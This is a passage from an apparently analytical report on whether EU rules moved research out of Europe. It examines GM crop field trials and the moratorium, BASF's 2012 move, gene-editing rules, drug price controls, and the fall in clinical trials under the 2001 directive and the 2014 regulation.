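The Commission's often-repeated figure of 61% for the private sector therefore describes about 37 of 61 companies. The table also gives a rough idea of the missing baseline, the cancellation rate in ordinary years. Between a fifth and a quarter of universities and public institutes, which had no seed to sell, had cancelled a project. If companies had done the same in a normal period, the moratorium and everything that came with it would account for somewhat over half of the company figure. This estimate is loose because companies may always cancel more often than universities, and politics may have affected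 the universities too.

Respondents most often blamed regulation, meaning an unclear legal position and unclear or demanding safety tests, and a market made uncertain by low acceptance of GM products. Menrad reports that between 16% and 21% of all respondents marked these reasons. CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* reports that 22% named legal uncertainty as the main reason. The Nature Biotechnology story ranked legal uncertainty first, then low public acceptance, then market prospects. Five percentage points in this sample are about eight organisations, so the order of the reasons matters less than the fact that respondents chose all of them about equally often.

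These reasons also depend on each other. The five ministers who stopped approvals came from countries where the public opposed GM crops in the 2002 survey, and the halt made the market uncertain. A respondent who ticked "unclear legal situation" may have been reporting an indirect effect of public opinion. Universities gave different reasons, mostly a lack of money and doubts about whether the project would work. The Nature Biotechnology story presented this as a sign that politics had influenced grant decisions, but university projects often run out of money or fail in ordinary years too.

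Companies complained less about strictness than about uncertainty. Menrad quotes their objection to a "constantly changing regulatory environment" and reports that they also blamed politicians for avoiding a clear decision and interfering in individual cases. Menrad thinks a strict but clear law can help new products, and cites studies of organic food and of foods with added health benefits. German drug companies had made much the same complaint about courts and permits in the 1980s.

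### How many of the cancelled projects moved?

The evidence behind the Commission's claim that large companies had moved research abroad is thin. The survey counted cancelled projects, and neither Menrad nor Lheureux and Menrad give a number for projects that continued in another country. In their 2004 article, Lheureux and Menrad list relocation among the possible results of a long slowdown. They write that large companies "will continue relocating their research", which implies that some had already begun, but not how many. In 2003 Menrad predicted to the press that companies would be more likely to move the longer the moratorium lasted, according to Times Higher Education's *Putting GM trials back on the table* (2003). The Commission had presented relocation as fact two months earlier.

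The industry association EuropaBio made a similar unsupported inference. Bionity's *Dramatic fall in EU genetically modified organism research, says report* describes development as "being displaced to other countries" because small companies were cutting their research and large ones were continuing theirs outside the EU. But when a small company gives up a project, the work moves abroad only if someone there takes it over. A large company that continues its research outside the EU may only be keeping a programme it has had there for years.

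Small companies probably cancelled their research for good. They had few staff and little money, most had no foreign site to move to, and Lheureux and Menrad expected them not to return to the field. Large companies had laboratories on several continents and could shift work between them. Joyce Tait, who directed a research centre on genomics and society at Edinburgh University, gave the most direct testimony that they did. In 2003 Tait told Nature Biotechnology that early-stage research was beginning to move overseas, and predicted that multinationals would not keep their research headquarters in Europe without a market there. Tait gave no figures, but the prediction came true at BASF nine years later.

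Tait also said that companies had been "holding off" until the new rules arrived, an outcome the Commission's announcement left out. In a register, a delayed trial looks the same as a cancelled one until it resumes, and after 2002 many did resume. Notifications rose from 56 in 2002 to 111 in 2007. About 30 of the 111 came from countries that joined the EU in 2004 and 2007, so the older members had gone from 56 to about 80, roughly a third of their 1997 level. Large companies led the recovery, filing about 35% of notifications in 2003 and almost 80% in 2007. Companies may therefore have resumed some of the work that the survey recorded as cancelled in 2002, or replaced it with something similar, once approvals were possible again.

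Scientific papers provide further, weaker evidence of the decline. According to figures that Menrad reproduces, the number of European biotechnology papers grew strongly during the 1990s, and plant biotechnology was the only branch to decline in the second half of the decade. Medical biotechnology grew under the same European laboratory rules, so those rules cannot have been the main obstacle. Menrad attributes the decline to legal uncertainty about sales. But the figures end in 2000, and papers usually appear years after the work begins, so the decline must have started before the ministers acted.

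### BASF in 2012

In January 2012, BASF announced that it would move its plant biotechnology headquarters from Limburgerhof, Germany, to Raleigh, North Carolina. It became the best-known example critics of Europe's GMO law give of research moving abroad. Chemistry World's *German chemical giant moves its transgenic plant operations* reported that Europe would lose 140 jobs. BASF cut its Limburgerhof staff from 157 to 11 and closed two smaller sites in Germany and Sweden. It kept research laboratories in Ghent, Belgium, and in Berlin.

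The job figures do not show how much research moved to the United States. Limburgerhof alone lost 146 posts, more than the 140 for all of Europe, so if 140 is the net loss, other European sites must have gained some. That agrees with DW's *Giving in?* (2012), which reported that many of the posts would move either to the United States or to Berlin and Belgium. Nobody published how many went to the United States and how many stayed in Europe.

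Only part of the research moved abroad. BASF cancelled the crops it had designed for European fields because it had no reason to keep developing them in Raleigh. New money went to crops for the Americas and Asia.

Stefan Marcinowski, the board member responsible, attributed the decision to a lack of acceptance among "the majority of consumers, farmers and politicians". He did not mention the law, though BASF had spent 13 years obtaining approval for Amflora, a potato grown for industrial starch. In 2012, Amflora was one of only two GM crops that farmers in the EU could legally grow, along with a maize from the American company Monsanto. Amflora had already been approved when BASF gave it up, so a ban on selling it can't have been the reason.

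Shoppers' distaste for GM food does not explain Amflora's fate well either, because its starch went to industrial customers. Opposition in Germany and political delay hurt it instead. BASF had to guard its test fields constantly, and politicians had held up the approval for more than a decade.

BASF dropped the crops it could sell only in Europe and kept developing crops it could sell elsewhere, partly in its laboratories in Ghent and Berlin. If research permits had been the problem, it would have closed those laboratories too. This suggests that the deciding reason was the loss of the European market, which both the law and public hostility had helped to destroy. BASF then moved the headquarters to where its customers were. EuropaBio likewise complained at the time that research jobs were going to the places where companies produced biotech crops.

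A company with a disappointing product has reason to blame the public, so its public explanation may be incomplete. Ignacio Chapela, a microbial ecologist at Berkeley who had once worked for the Swiss company Sandoz, told Chemistry World that GM crops had been oversold and that the industry needed to shrink. But BASF kept investing in the same technology for American and Asian farmers, which suggests that it had not lost faith in GM crops.

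### A second decline, with no new law

BASF left during a second decline in field trials, which is harder to explain than the first. Ichim (2020), in *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*, counted 868 notifications between 2002 and 2018 and found that the annual number fell by 89% in the last eight of those years. From 2014 to 2018 it was about ten a year. No moratorium was in force, and the directive on field trials was the same one that applied when applications doubled between 2002 and 2007.

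Ichim blames that directive and activists who destroyed test plots, among other things. The directive may have made trials expensive, but it stayed the same, so it cannot by itself explain both the rise and the fall. Companies were still able to get permits. Zimny (2023), in *Regulation of GMO field trials in the EU and new genomic techniques*, counted 915 notifications from 2002 to 2022, of which national authorities had approved 680.

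Public opinion does not follow the trials closely either. Support for GM food fell from 42% in 2002 to 26% in 2010, a period in which trials had recovered. Ichim finds that worry about GM ingredients dropped from 66% in 2010 to 27% in 2019, while trials were disappearing. The size of that drop is uncertain because GM ingredients ranked sixth among food worries in 2010 and eighth in 2019, so the surveys may have asked the question differently, but opposition had certainly not surged.

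The best remaining explanation is that companies had stopped expecting to sell anything. In 28 years the EU authorised only three GM plants for cultivation, and by 2018 farmers could still buy only one, a maize first approved in 1998. Little of it was grown, 95% of it in Spain. The prospects for selling imported GM food to consumers were hardly better. Lucht (2015), in *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops*, notes that the EU had authorised more than 60 GM crops for import as food or feed, yet shops in most countries stocked almost no food with a GM label. Retailers and food makers were keeping out products that the law allowed.

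### The 2018 ruling on gene editing

Older genetic modification usually inserted a gene from another species. Newer gene-editing tools such as CRISPR can change a single letter of a plant's own DNA, which may also happen by chance in nature. On 25 July 2018, the EU Court of Justice ruled that plants made this way must go through the same approval as other GMOs.

The ruling is an awkward test of whether rules drive research away, because field trials had already fallen to about ten a year, leaving almost no trials for it to reduce. Zimny's averages are about 81 notifications a year in the decade from 2002 and about 10 a year from 2013 to 2022. Any harm from the ruling would have been in trials that never began. Zimny does observe that the rapid spread of gene editing in laboratories had no visible effect on the number of European trials.

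Unlike the moratorium, the ruling gave breeders a clear reason to work abroad even on crops they meant to sell there. According to Zimny, the rules for trials suit breeding badly. An applicant has to describe the inserted DNA and the carrier that brought it in, though a plant with one changed letter of DNA may contain neither. The permit covers only the variety named in the application, but breeders cross plants and select among the offspring, so they soon have a plant that the permit does not cover. Permits are also tied to particular plots. Excluding the largest trials, the average plot in the past decade measured 0.4 hectares, less than a football pitch.

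By contrast, the United States and several other exporting countries exempt some edited plants from GMO rules entirely. Britain changed its rules after leaving the EU, and a researcher there whose edited plant could have arisen naturally now only has to notify the government 20 days before planting. The first such trials began about a month after the change.

Surveys of breeders are the main evidence on projects that never started. Euroseeds, formerly the European Seed Association, surveyed breeding companies after the ruling, and its employee Petra Jorasch published the results in 2020. A sizeable minority of the companies said they had stopped or cut back gene-editing research. That is plausible, but the association's members stood to gain from a change in the law. The answers also combine cancelled and postponed research, and they don't measure how much moved abroad.

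Patent counts by region measure only Europe's share, which also falls when China and the United States invest more. To show that research moved, one would have to follow inventors or companies that used to file from Europe and now file from elsewhere.

### The 2026 regulation and what would show a return

The European Parliament adopted the regulation on new genomic techniques on 17 June 2026 (European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026). The regulation classifies edited plants by the changes in their DNA rather than by the method that produced them (Europe Sun, *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*).

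Plants in the first category, NGT-1, have only a limited number and type of changes, which conventional breeding could also have produced. Once the authorities have verified this, the law treats them like any other plant. At Parliament's insistence, plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce their own insecticide cannot qualify. Those two traits had dominated Europe's earlier trials. The second category, NGT-2, covers more extensive changes and remains under the existing GMO rules, which require a risk assessment and an authorisation before sale. Both categories apply to imported plants as well as European ones.

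Once the rules apply, in July 2028, the number of field-trial notifications will be a misleading measure of whether research is returning to Europe. An NGT-1 plant that counts as conventional should no longer need a GMO permit for a field trial, so it will drop out of the register that Ichim and Zimny used. Notifications could fall below ten a year while the number of edited plants in European fields multiplies. Requests to verify NGT-1 status will be a better measure, if we also know where the applicant did the breeding.

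That second piece of information matters because companies can sell in a more open European market without doing research there. An American company could get NGT-1 status for a maize it bred in Iowa and sell the seed in France without moving any research to Europe. Better evidence that research is returning would be new trials of crops bred for European conditions, such as sugar beet, oilseed rape and wheat, and new research posts at sites like Ghent. Trials may also dip before 2028 while companies wait for the easier rules, so one should compare later figures with the average for the 2010s rather than with 2027.

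In the meantime, Britain can be compared with the EU, because its rules for trials of edited plants were already light in 2022 while the EU's stayed heavy. If British trials multiplied and EU trials did not, the rules on trials were probably holding research back. If neither changed much, the cause was more likely the market, which Britain could not enlarge by itself. In either case, Germany's experience after 1993 gives reason not to expect laboratories already established abroad to return.

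### Was it a loss?

Opponents of GM crops saw the decline of this research as a success. When BASF left, Adrian Bebb of Friends of the Earth called it a good day for consumers and farmers, and said it would let Europe move towards greener farming that the public accepted. Dirk Zimmermann of Greenpeace told DW that the technology was uncontrollable and its risks incalculable. Chapela argued that GM crops had not reduced the use of weedkillers and insecticides as promised, and that many had increased both.

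A reader can accept the argument behind these views without sharing them. If most people in a country do not want a product, research to develop it is worth less to them, and ending that research frees scientists and money for other work. Counting every cancelled GM trial as a loss assumes that every trial was worth having. The opponents also had a democratic case. In the Commission's 2002 survey, the public was on average opposed to GM crops in all five countries whose ministers began the moratorium, although the survey came three years after their decision.

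The halt also applied to Spain, Portugal, Ireland, Finland, Britain, Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany, where the public tended to support GM crops. Their breeders lost the European market too, so French voters' choice also affected Spanish seed. Since the 2026 vote the positions have reversed, and sceptical countries have to live with a common rule they might not have chosen. Critics of the vote, writing in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), accuse Parliament of failing to protect consumers, farmers and breeders.

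Cancelling trials had drawbacks even for people who distrust the technology, because public institutes and universities used some of the trials to study what critics worry about, such as whether genes from modified oilseed rape spread to other plants. Maurice Moloney, who ran the British research institute Rothamsted in 2012, feared that European farmers would also miss out on useful crops developed without genetic modification, because companies were moving the centre of crop science away from Europe.

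The policy largely kept GM crops out of European fields outside Spain, as some of its supporters wanted. It achieved much less for those who thought the crops dangerous anywhere, since the area planted with them worldwide grew from 58.7 million hectares in 2002 to 191.7 million in 2018, and the EU continued to authorise GM crop imports.

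## Did drug price controls move pharmaceutical research out of Europe?

European governments limit what companies can earn from medicines sold there, though Europe never closed its market to new medicines as it did to new GM crops. The limits apply no matter where a company developed a medicine, so it cannot avoid them by moving its laboratories. If price controls drove research out of Europe, the effect must have been indirect, for example by making Europe a less important market or by damaging relations between companies and governments.

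### How governments limit prices

Most European governments set the price of a new medicine or the amount that public insurance will pay for it. Many use the prices in neighbouring countries as a guide. Under reference pricing, the insurer groups medicines that can replace each other and pays the same maximum for all of them. The milder version groups only medicines with the same active ingredient. The stricter version, therapeutic reference pricing, also groups different medicines for the same illness, so the insurer might pay no more for a new patented drug than for a cheap older one. Britain has instead limited the profits that companies make on sales to the health service.

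A drug price cut in one country can lower prices in others. *Pharmaceutical regulation in Europe and its impact on corporate R&D* (Eger and Mahlich, 2014) cites an estimate that every euro Germany takes off a price lowers prices elsewhere by up to 36 cents, because other governments compare their prices with Germany's.

Price controls have held down drug prices in Europe. Golec and Vernon (2006) found in *European Pharmaceutical Price Regulation, Firm Profitability, and R&D Spending* that between 1986 and 2004 European drug prices rose about as fast as other prices, while American drug prices outpaced inflation in almost every year. Ho and Pakes (2024) report in *Policy Options for the Drug Pricing Conundrum* that by 2024 American prices were more than two and a half times those in other rich countries.

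### How much research do price limits end?

Lower drug prices discourage research by reducing both what a company expects to earn from future drugs and its income from existing ones, which large companies use to pay for most of their research. The company may respond by cutting research in any country, so a French price cut could eliminate jobs in New Jersey as easily as in Lyon.

Economists agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size. Among the studies Eger and Mahlich review, one associates a 10% rise in drug prices with 5.8% more research spending. Another simulates American prices falling to the level of other countries and finds that companies would cut their research by 23% to 33%. The threat of price controls may also reduce research. *Pharmaceutical Stock Price Reactions to Price Constraint Threats and Firm-Level R&D Spending* (Golec, Hegde and Vernon, 2005) estimates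 that President Clinton's 1993 health plan, which would have restrained drug prices, reduced research spending by $1.6 billion although Congress never passed it.

The US Congressional Budget Office projected a much smaller effect from a recent American law that lets Medicare, the public insurance for older people, negotiate some drug prices. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* reports the projection as only 1% fewer new drugs over 30 years. The estimates differ partly because the law covers certain older drugs for one group of patients, while the simulation covers the whole American market. But *Evidence to inform biopharmaceutical policy*, a 2024 review, still describes the size of the trade-off as poorly understood.

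Eger and Mahlich tested the effect of European prices on 20 of the world's largest drug companies between 2000 and 2008. They had no direct measure of how much regulation each company faced, so they used the share of its sales that came from Europe. The proportion of revenue that companies spent on research rose with their European share until it reached about a third, then fell. The result is weak, since it was statistically significant with only one of their two methods. The other method would put the turning point at about 27%. A company's European share also depends on what it sells, and companies whose drugs suit American patients have more reason to invest in research whatever Europe does. The test measures only how much companies spent on research, so it can't show whether they moved that research out of Europe.

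### The transatlantic gap

Golec and Vernon took their figures on research location from the European and American drug makers' associations, which record spending by where companies do the work. "Europe" here includes Switzerland and Britain. The last two rows of the table count new medicines by the home region of the company that introduced them.

| | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending, 1986 | $4.8 billion | $3.9 billion |
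| Research spending, 2004 | $26.7 billion | $30.6 billion |
| Yearly growth after inflation, 1987–1991 | 6.6% | 9.9% |
| Yearly growth after inflation, 2000–2004 | 2.8% | 7.6% |
| New medicines, 1987–1991 | 101 | 54 |
| New medicines, 2000–2004 | 57 | 70 |

Europe lost its lead in pharmaceutical research, but companies did not withdraw. Over the whole period, their research spending grew by an average of 5.4% a year after inflation in Europe and 8.8% in the United States, so Europe's share fell.

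Golec and Vernon estimate that Europe lost 46 new medicines and 1,680 research jobs to price controls over those years. They calculate how much more companies would have spent on research in Europe if that spending had kept growing at 6.6% a year, the average for 1987 to 1991, instead of the actual 5.4%. Discounted at 10% a year, the difference is $4.96 billion in 1985 dollars, about what companies spent in Europe in 1986. Dividing that by $108.6 million, an estimate of the research cost of one new drug, gives 46.

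This calculation does not include price controls. Golec and Vernon attribute the whole slowdown to them, but European governments were already holding prices down in the benchmark years, 1987 to 1991. Growth slowed by 3.8 percentage points in Europe, but it also slowed in the United States, by 2.3 points, or by 3.3 using the lower of Golec and Vernon's two figures for recent American growth. They suspect that political pressure on American prices explains the American slowdown. If its causes were common to both regions, though, European price controls and everything else specific to Europe would together account for only 0.5 to 1.5 points of Europe's slowdown.

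The estimate also does not separate cancellation from relocation, because it counts a medicine as lost to Europe even if the company developed it in America instead. Golec and Vernon's counts allow a rough check. European companies introduced 44 fewer medicines in 2000–2004 than in 1987–1991, and American companies introduced 16 more. If all 16 came from research that had left Europe, the leakage rate would be 36%, and the other 28 medicines would be lost altogether. But the counts go by the company's nationality, so they miss any research that a European company moved to its own American laboratory.

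European drug companies moved a larger share of their research to the United States. Between 1990 and 2002, the share of their research spending in Europe fell from 73% to 58%, while the American share rose from 26% to 34%. The American increase accounts for about half of Europe's decline. The rest went to other countries, many of which, such as Japan and Canada, also limit drug prices.

European companies spent enough on research in America to explain why Europe lost its lead. Foreign companies spent $7.9 billion on drug research in the United States in 2003. European owners held 80% to 90% of foreign drug companies' assets there, so they probably accounted for $6 billion to $7 billion of that spending. American companies spent $3.2 billion on drug research in all other countries combined in 2002. If every company had done its research at home, Europe would have been a few billion dollars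 ahead in 2004 instead of $4 billion behind. This is only an approximation because the figures come from different sources and years.

Low prices may have contributed to this. Four large European groups, Pharmacia, Aventis, GlaxoSmithKline and Novartis, moved their research or operational headquarters to the United States between 1995 and 2002. Their stated reasons included growing American sales and the need to run trials there. Among the 13 European companies that published the figures, the American share of combined American and European sales rose from 43% in 1998 to 57% in 2004. Low prices had made the European market smaller than it would otherwise have been, and research headquarters moved towards the larger market, as BASF's plant biotechnology headquarters did. But German drug companies had been buying American laboratories since the 1970s to get access to American science, so sales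 cannot be the only reason.

Golec and Vernon's most detailed case is Bayer. Spain and France set the price of Adalat, Bayer's second best-selling drug, 40% below the English price, and wholesalers bought it there to resell in England. When Bayer restricted supplies, the European Commission fined it in 1996 and ordered it to stop. Worldwide sales of Adalat fell by 4% in 1998 and 3% in 1999. In those years Bayer cut its European research spending by 1% and then 14%, and raised its American research spending by 8% and then 31%. The timing is consistent with price controls moving research abroad, but losing 3% or 4% of one drug's sales seems too small a reason for so large a shift, and Bayer was already doing much of its gene technology research in America.

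### Was Europe behind in new drugs as well?

Less spending does not necessarily lead to fewer or worse drugs. Eger and Mahlich cite the health economists Grabowski and Wang, among others, for the view that most new drugs now originate in the United States. The sociologist Donald Light has disputed that Europe fell behind, arguing that it did better than the United States for the money it spent.

Golec and Vernon's own figures give Light some support. Between 2000 and 2004 the European companies in their sample spent $117 billion on research and the American ones $169 billion. Divided by the number of new medicines in the table, that is about $2.1 billion for each European medicine and $2.4 billion for each American one. The comparison is crude because medicines launched in those years came from research done long before, the spending and the medicines do not come from exactly the same companies,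 and a breakthrough counts the same as a minor variation. Light and his colleague Lexchin argue that companies put most research money into drugs that improve only slightly on existing ones. If so, some of the research that price controls discouraged would have done little for patients, though nobody has shown that the controls discouraged mainly that kind.

The spending gap has widened since. In *Factors affecting location of biopharmaceutical investments and implications for European policy*, Wilsdon, Armstrong and colleagues (2022) found that Europe's share of company research spending across Europe, the United States, Japan and China fell from 41% in 2001 to 31% in 2020, while China's rose from 1% to 8%. European spending still grew by 3.7% a year between 2010 and 2020, and Europe had about 30% more drug research staff in 2020 than in 2001. Wilsdon and colleagues found no sign that China's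 growth came at Europe's expense.

### Do companies avoid European countries with price controls?

If price controls affect where companies locate, the effect should also appear within Europe, where the controls differ by country. Koenig and MacGarvie's comparison of 527 investments is the best test of this. Because it covers only investments in Europe, it can help explain why a company chose London over Madrid, but it cannot show whether price controls sent a laboratory to Boston.

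Koenig and MacGarvie found that companies were less likely to invest in countries with price controls. The effect was most robust for administrative offices and did not extend to factories. It was less clear for research laboratories, which matter most to the claim that price controls moved research out of Europe.

In an earlier version, *Regulatory policy and the location of bio-pharmaceutical FDI in Europe*, Koenig and MacGarvie (2009) give more detail on a smaller sample of 294 new sites from 2002 to 2006. They modelled each company's choice among 27 countries, allowing for taxes, labour costs, language and access to customers. In Western Europe, the odds that a company would choose a country were about 40% lower if that country had price controls. New sales and administrative offices accounted for most of this difference, perhaps because a company has less use for a marketing team where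 the state sets the price.

No country introduced or abolished direct price controls in those five years, so the model cannot easily separate their effect from that of other lasting differences between countries. Britain, which the model treats as having no price controls, received 52 of the sites, more than any other country. But it also shares a language with the United States, which made a country considerably more attractive to American companies in the model. Ireland had price controls and still came third, with 31.

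Koenig and MacGarvie therefore also looked at countries that changed their rules. Three adopted therapeutic reference pricing during the period: Hungary in 2003 (for one class of drugs), Germany in 2004 and Denmark in 2005. Afterwards, the odds that a company would choose them for an investment were 54% lower than the model would otherwise predict. Research was the only type of investment with a statistically clear fall.

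The simple counts make that result look less solid. Germany received 13 of Europe's 103 new sites in the two years before its change and 21 of 191 in the three years after, so its share fell only from 13% to 11%. The shares of Denmark and Hungary roughly halved, but the numbers were small. Denmark received 12 sites in the three years before and 5 in the two years after, and Hungary received 3 in the year before and 7 in the four years after. Two or three different decisions would have changed those shares noticeably. In the 2011 study, which had a larger sample, the strongest effect was in administration.

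German reforms seem to have moved at least one research group. In August 2003 the newspaper Die Welt reported that Pfizer would transfer a group from Freiburg to Britain because of the reforms, affecting 150 jobs. This is a relocation in the strict sense, but to another European country, and Britain limited drug companies' profits.

### Prices in exchange for factories

Ahlering found more investment under stricter price controls, which seems to contradict all this. Ahlering measured strictness by counting the price control methods each government used, from one in the United States to seven in Italy and Spain. For each additional method a country used, the share of a company's worldwide staff based there was about 20% larger, after allowing for population, taxes and other differences. Drug approval times and patent protection had no significant link with investment.

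Executives whom Ahlering interviewed gave nearly the same explanation. They said companies invest in countries with price controls in return for better prices. One executive said, "For years, governments have blackmailed us." Another former executive described meetings in which officials never made an explicit demand, but remarked that the company did a lot of business in the country and had not built anything there. In France, according to one account, a company that built a factory could keep another 2% of profits, and one that built a research centre could keep another 5%. An executive also reported that after the company closed a plant, a government cut its drug prices by 5%.

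The two studies can both be right, because they measure different things. Ahlering counted staff in 1999, including factory workers and sales representatives hired over decades. Koenig and MacGarvie counted new sites, and found that price controls did not keep factories away. A company may well build a factory in France to win a better price and still open its European head office in London. Ahlering's count of price-control methods is also a poor measure of strictness, since a country with seven mild methods scores higher than one with three severe ones.

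Price controls can attract investment instead of driving it away when a government gives better prices to companies that invest locally. Some of the factories and laboratories in countries with strict price controls may be there because of the controls.

### What companies say decides location

The European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA), the drug makers' lobby in Brussels, commissioned the report by Wilsdon and colleagues at the consultancy Charles River Associates. They reviewed earlier surveys and, in the summer of 2022, interviewed senior executives of 15 companies about actual investments, including ones by Roche, Sanofi, Pfizer and Moderna.

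The executives said a company's existing sites matter most in deciding where to put a research centre, followed by good universities and skilled scientists. Large companies have few such centres (Pfizer lists eight), and a new one in Europe often replaces an old one in Europe. EFPIA's *Factors affecting the location of biopharmaceutical investments* (2022), a summary of the report, lists ten of the largest companies, all of which do research in their home countries. Earlier surveys consistently rank cost among the least important factors for research centres, but taxes and other costs matter much more for factories.

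The report does not list drug prices among the main reasons companies choose a site for a research centre, although it treats them as more important for cell and gene therapies, which companies consider riskier. EFPIA had a strong reason to stress prices, since its members want higher ones and its summary asks for pricing policies that support innovation. That makes the report's emphasis on science more believable. The report is weaker evidence about the total amount of research, because low prices could leave a company with less to spend even if it chooses its sites for their universities.

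The report shows that a growing market attracts research. By 2022, 11 of the 15 largest drug companies had a major research centre in mainland China, most of them in Shanghai. The consultants attribute this to the size of the Chinese market and a rapid increase in the number of Chinese scientists. The companies did not close European centres to build these.

Their leading example of a decision based on science was MSD's plan, announced in 2020, for a research centre costing more than $1.3 billion near King's Cross station in London. MSD, an American company known as Merck in the United States, chose London for its universities, staff and transport links, although Britain limits what it pays for medicines.

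In September 2025 MSD abandoned its London project and ended its drug discovery work in the city. It said that successive British governments had undervalued new medicines and done too little to attract investment. This statement deserves attention under the tests for companies' statements, because MSD gave up a particular site it had named. But MSD also wanted higher British prices, and it was cutting costs across the company. Britain already limited prices when MSD chose London, so price limits alone cannot explain why it changed its mind five years later.

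In the meantime, President Trump had begun pressing drug companies to lower their American prices towards those in other rich countries. The same month, he announced a 100% tariff on imported branded medicines, exempting companies that were building factories in the United States. Much like the French price bonus, the tariff ties market access to where a company produces, but the American market is far larger. Because the exemption depends on factories, it gives companies no direct reason to move laboratories, though those that want to please Washington may also announce research in the United States. In December 2025 Britain agreed to pay more for new medicines, and the United States agreed to spare British medicines from the tariffs.

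## Did clinical trial rules send trials to other countries?

A company that sells medicines in Europe faces European prices wherever it does its research, but it can avoid European rules on testing by running trials elsewhere. The EU's medicines agency accepts results from Argentina or Australia if the trials met comparable ethical and scientific standards. Trials are also easier to place abroad than laboratories, because a trial's sponsor (the company or university responsible for it) does not own the participating hospitals and chooses them again for each trial. If rules that depend on where research is done push it abroad, the effect should be easiest to find in clinical trials.

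### What the 2001 directive required

The Clinical Trials Directive, which governments had to apply from May 2004, set common minimum rules for testing medicines in people. In every country where a sponsor wanted to recruit patients, it needed approval from the national medicines authority and an ethics committee, each of which normally had up to 60 days to decide. The sponsor also had to manufacture the test drug to industrial standards, insure the patients, enter the trial in a European database and report unexpected serious side effects within 7 or 15 days. Universities, which in some countries had worked under lighter rules, now had much the same duties as drug companies.

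An EU directive sets a result that governments must achieve but leaves each government to write its own law. By 2007 the EU had 27 members, and so 27 versions of the rules. Countries required different documents and different ways of reporting side effects, and they did not always agree on whether a study counted as a drug trial. A sponsor recruiting in ten countries had to apply to ten authorities and at least ten ethics committees. If reviewers in one country wanted a change to the trial plan, the sponsor had to take the amended plan back to the other nine.

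The Clinical Trials Regulation of 2014 applies directly, without national versions. The sponsor files one application through an EU portal. One country leads a joint assessment of the science, while each country reviews local matters such as consent forms and the suitability of its hospitals, and then gives a single decision. The regulation could not take effect until the portal was ready, which delayed it to 31 January 2022. Until 31 January 2023 sponsors could choose between the old and new systems for new applications. After that they had to use the new one, and by January 2025 they had to transfer all trials still running.

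### Did trials decline because of the directive?

The directive made trials more expensive. Hearn and Sullivan (2007), in *The impact of the 'Clinical Trials' directive on the cost and conduct of non-commercial cancer trials in the UK*, surveyed the units that ran trials for the charity Cancer Research UK. They found that costs had doubled and that trials started later. These units could not move abroad, so if the directive reduced their work, trials were cancelled rather than relocated. But Hearn and Sullivan measured costs and delays, not the number of trials over time, so their survey can't show whether a decline had begun before 2004.

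ICREL, an EU-funded study of the Clinical Trials Directive's effects, surveyed companies, universities, authorities and ethics committees to compare 2003 with 2007. It found more paperwork, higher costs and longer delays. Because it covers only one year before the directive took effect and one year after, it cannot separate the directive's effect from an older trend.

Berendt, Håkansson and colleagues (2008) reviewed applications to the Danish medicines authority from 1993 to 2006 in *Effect of European Clinical Trials Directive on academic drug trials in Denmark*. The number of academic trials had been falling since the early 1990s, and the directive did not noticeably speed up the fall. Danish university hospitals had set up units to help researchers meet the new standards, which may have reduced the directive's effect. The data also end only two years after the directive began to apply.

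When the European Commission proposed the new regulation in 2012, it reported that applications for trials in the EU had fallen by 25% between 2007 and 2011. This is the most quoted figure, but the Commission added that it would be wrong to blame the directive alone. The fall began three years after the directive began to apply and coincided with the financial crisis. None of this evidence comes from tracking individual trials from one country to another.

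### From 22% to 12% of commercial trials

Today's debate relies mainly on IQVIA's *Assessing the clinical trial ecosystem in Europe* (2024). IQVIA runs trials for drug companies, and it did the study for the drug makers' lobby, EFPIA, and EFPIA's vaccine branch. IQVIA and EFPIA both had an interest in finding a problem that lighter rules could solve. IQVIA combined 22 public trial registers and counted the trials that started each year. The table gives its figures for commercial (company-sponsored) trials. The European Economic Area (EEA) is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The single-country column is the EEA total minus the multi-country trials.

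| Year | World | EEA | EEA share | EEA, multi-country | EEA, single-country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 5,802 | 1,287 | 22% | 714 | 573 |
| 2018 | 7,703 | 1,400 | 18% | 869 | 531 |
| 2021 | 10,318 | 1,602 | 16% | 1,053 | 549 |
| 2022 | 9,265 | 1,396 | 15% | 941 | 455 |
| 2023 | 7,990 | 997 | 12% | 697 | 300 |

The number of trials worldwide grew by 38% between 2013 and 2023. If the EEA had kept its share, its trials would have risen from 1,287 to about 1,772. Instead they fell to 997, which left a gap of 775. The drop from 1,287 accounts for 290 (37%) of the gap, and growth that took place elsewhere accounts for the other 485 (63%).

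Europe's share of trials fell before the number of trials did. Companies started 109 more trials in the EEA in 2022 than in 2013, but Europe's share had already dropped from 22% to 15%. The entire fall in the number of trials came in 2023.

The decline was also concentrated in trials confined to a single European country. Companies started nearly half as many of these in 2023 as in 2013, which accounts for 273 of the 290 trials lost, while multi-country trials with European sites fell only from 714 to 697. This doesn't fit well with the usual complaint about 27 national laws, because those laws burdened multi-country trials most, and a trial in one country had only one law to follow. On the other hand, single-country trials are often small early tests at one or two hospitals, which a company can run in Australia as easily as in Germany. A sponsor that needs 3,000 patients for a large late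 trial can't easily do without Europe.

The world total counts a trial once for each region where it has sites, so a trial in Germany and the United States appears twice. Europe's share of this total is therefore smaller than the proportion of trials that include Europe. When IQVIA counted each trial once, that proportion was about 28% in 2013 and 15% in 2023, so it also fell by about half.

### Why the Commission says 18% to 9%

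EU officials often use different figures. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2026), a staff paper that defends a new law, puts the EEA's share of trials at 18% in 2013 and 9% in 2023. These figures come from the same IQVIA study but include trials by universities and hospitals as well as companies. The EEA total fell from 2,424 to 1,978, while the world total rose from 13,255 to 22,041. The Commission's *Questions and answers on the European Biotech Act* use the commercial figures instead.

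The broader measure looks worse mainly because of China. Over the decade China's share of all trials rose from 8% to 29%, and the country accounted for about 60% of the world's growth in trials. In 2023 universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors ran 77% of Chinese trials, compared with 50% in the EEA. A Chinese hospital that tests a drug on its own patients would not have run that trial in Europe. If the EEA had kept its 18% share, it would have had about 2,050 more trials in 2023, but less than a quarter of that gap comes from a fall in the number of EEA trials. The commercial figures are better evidence of whether companies moved their trials.

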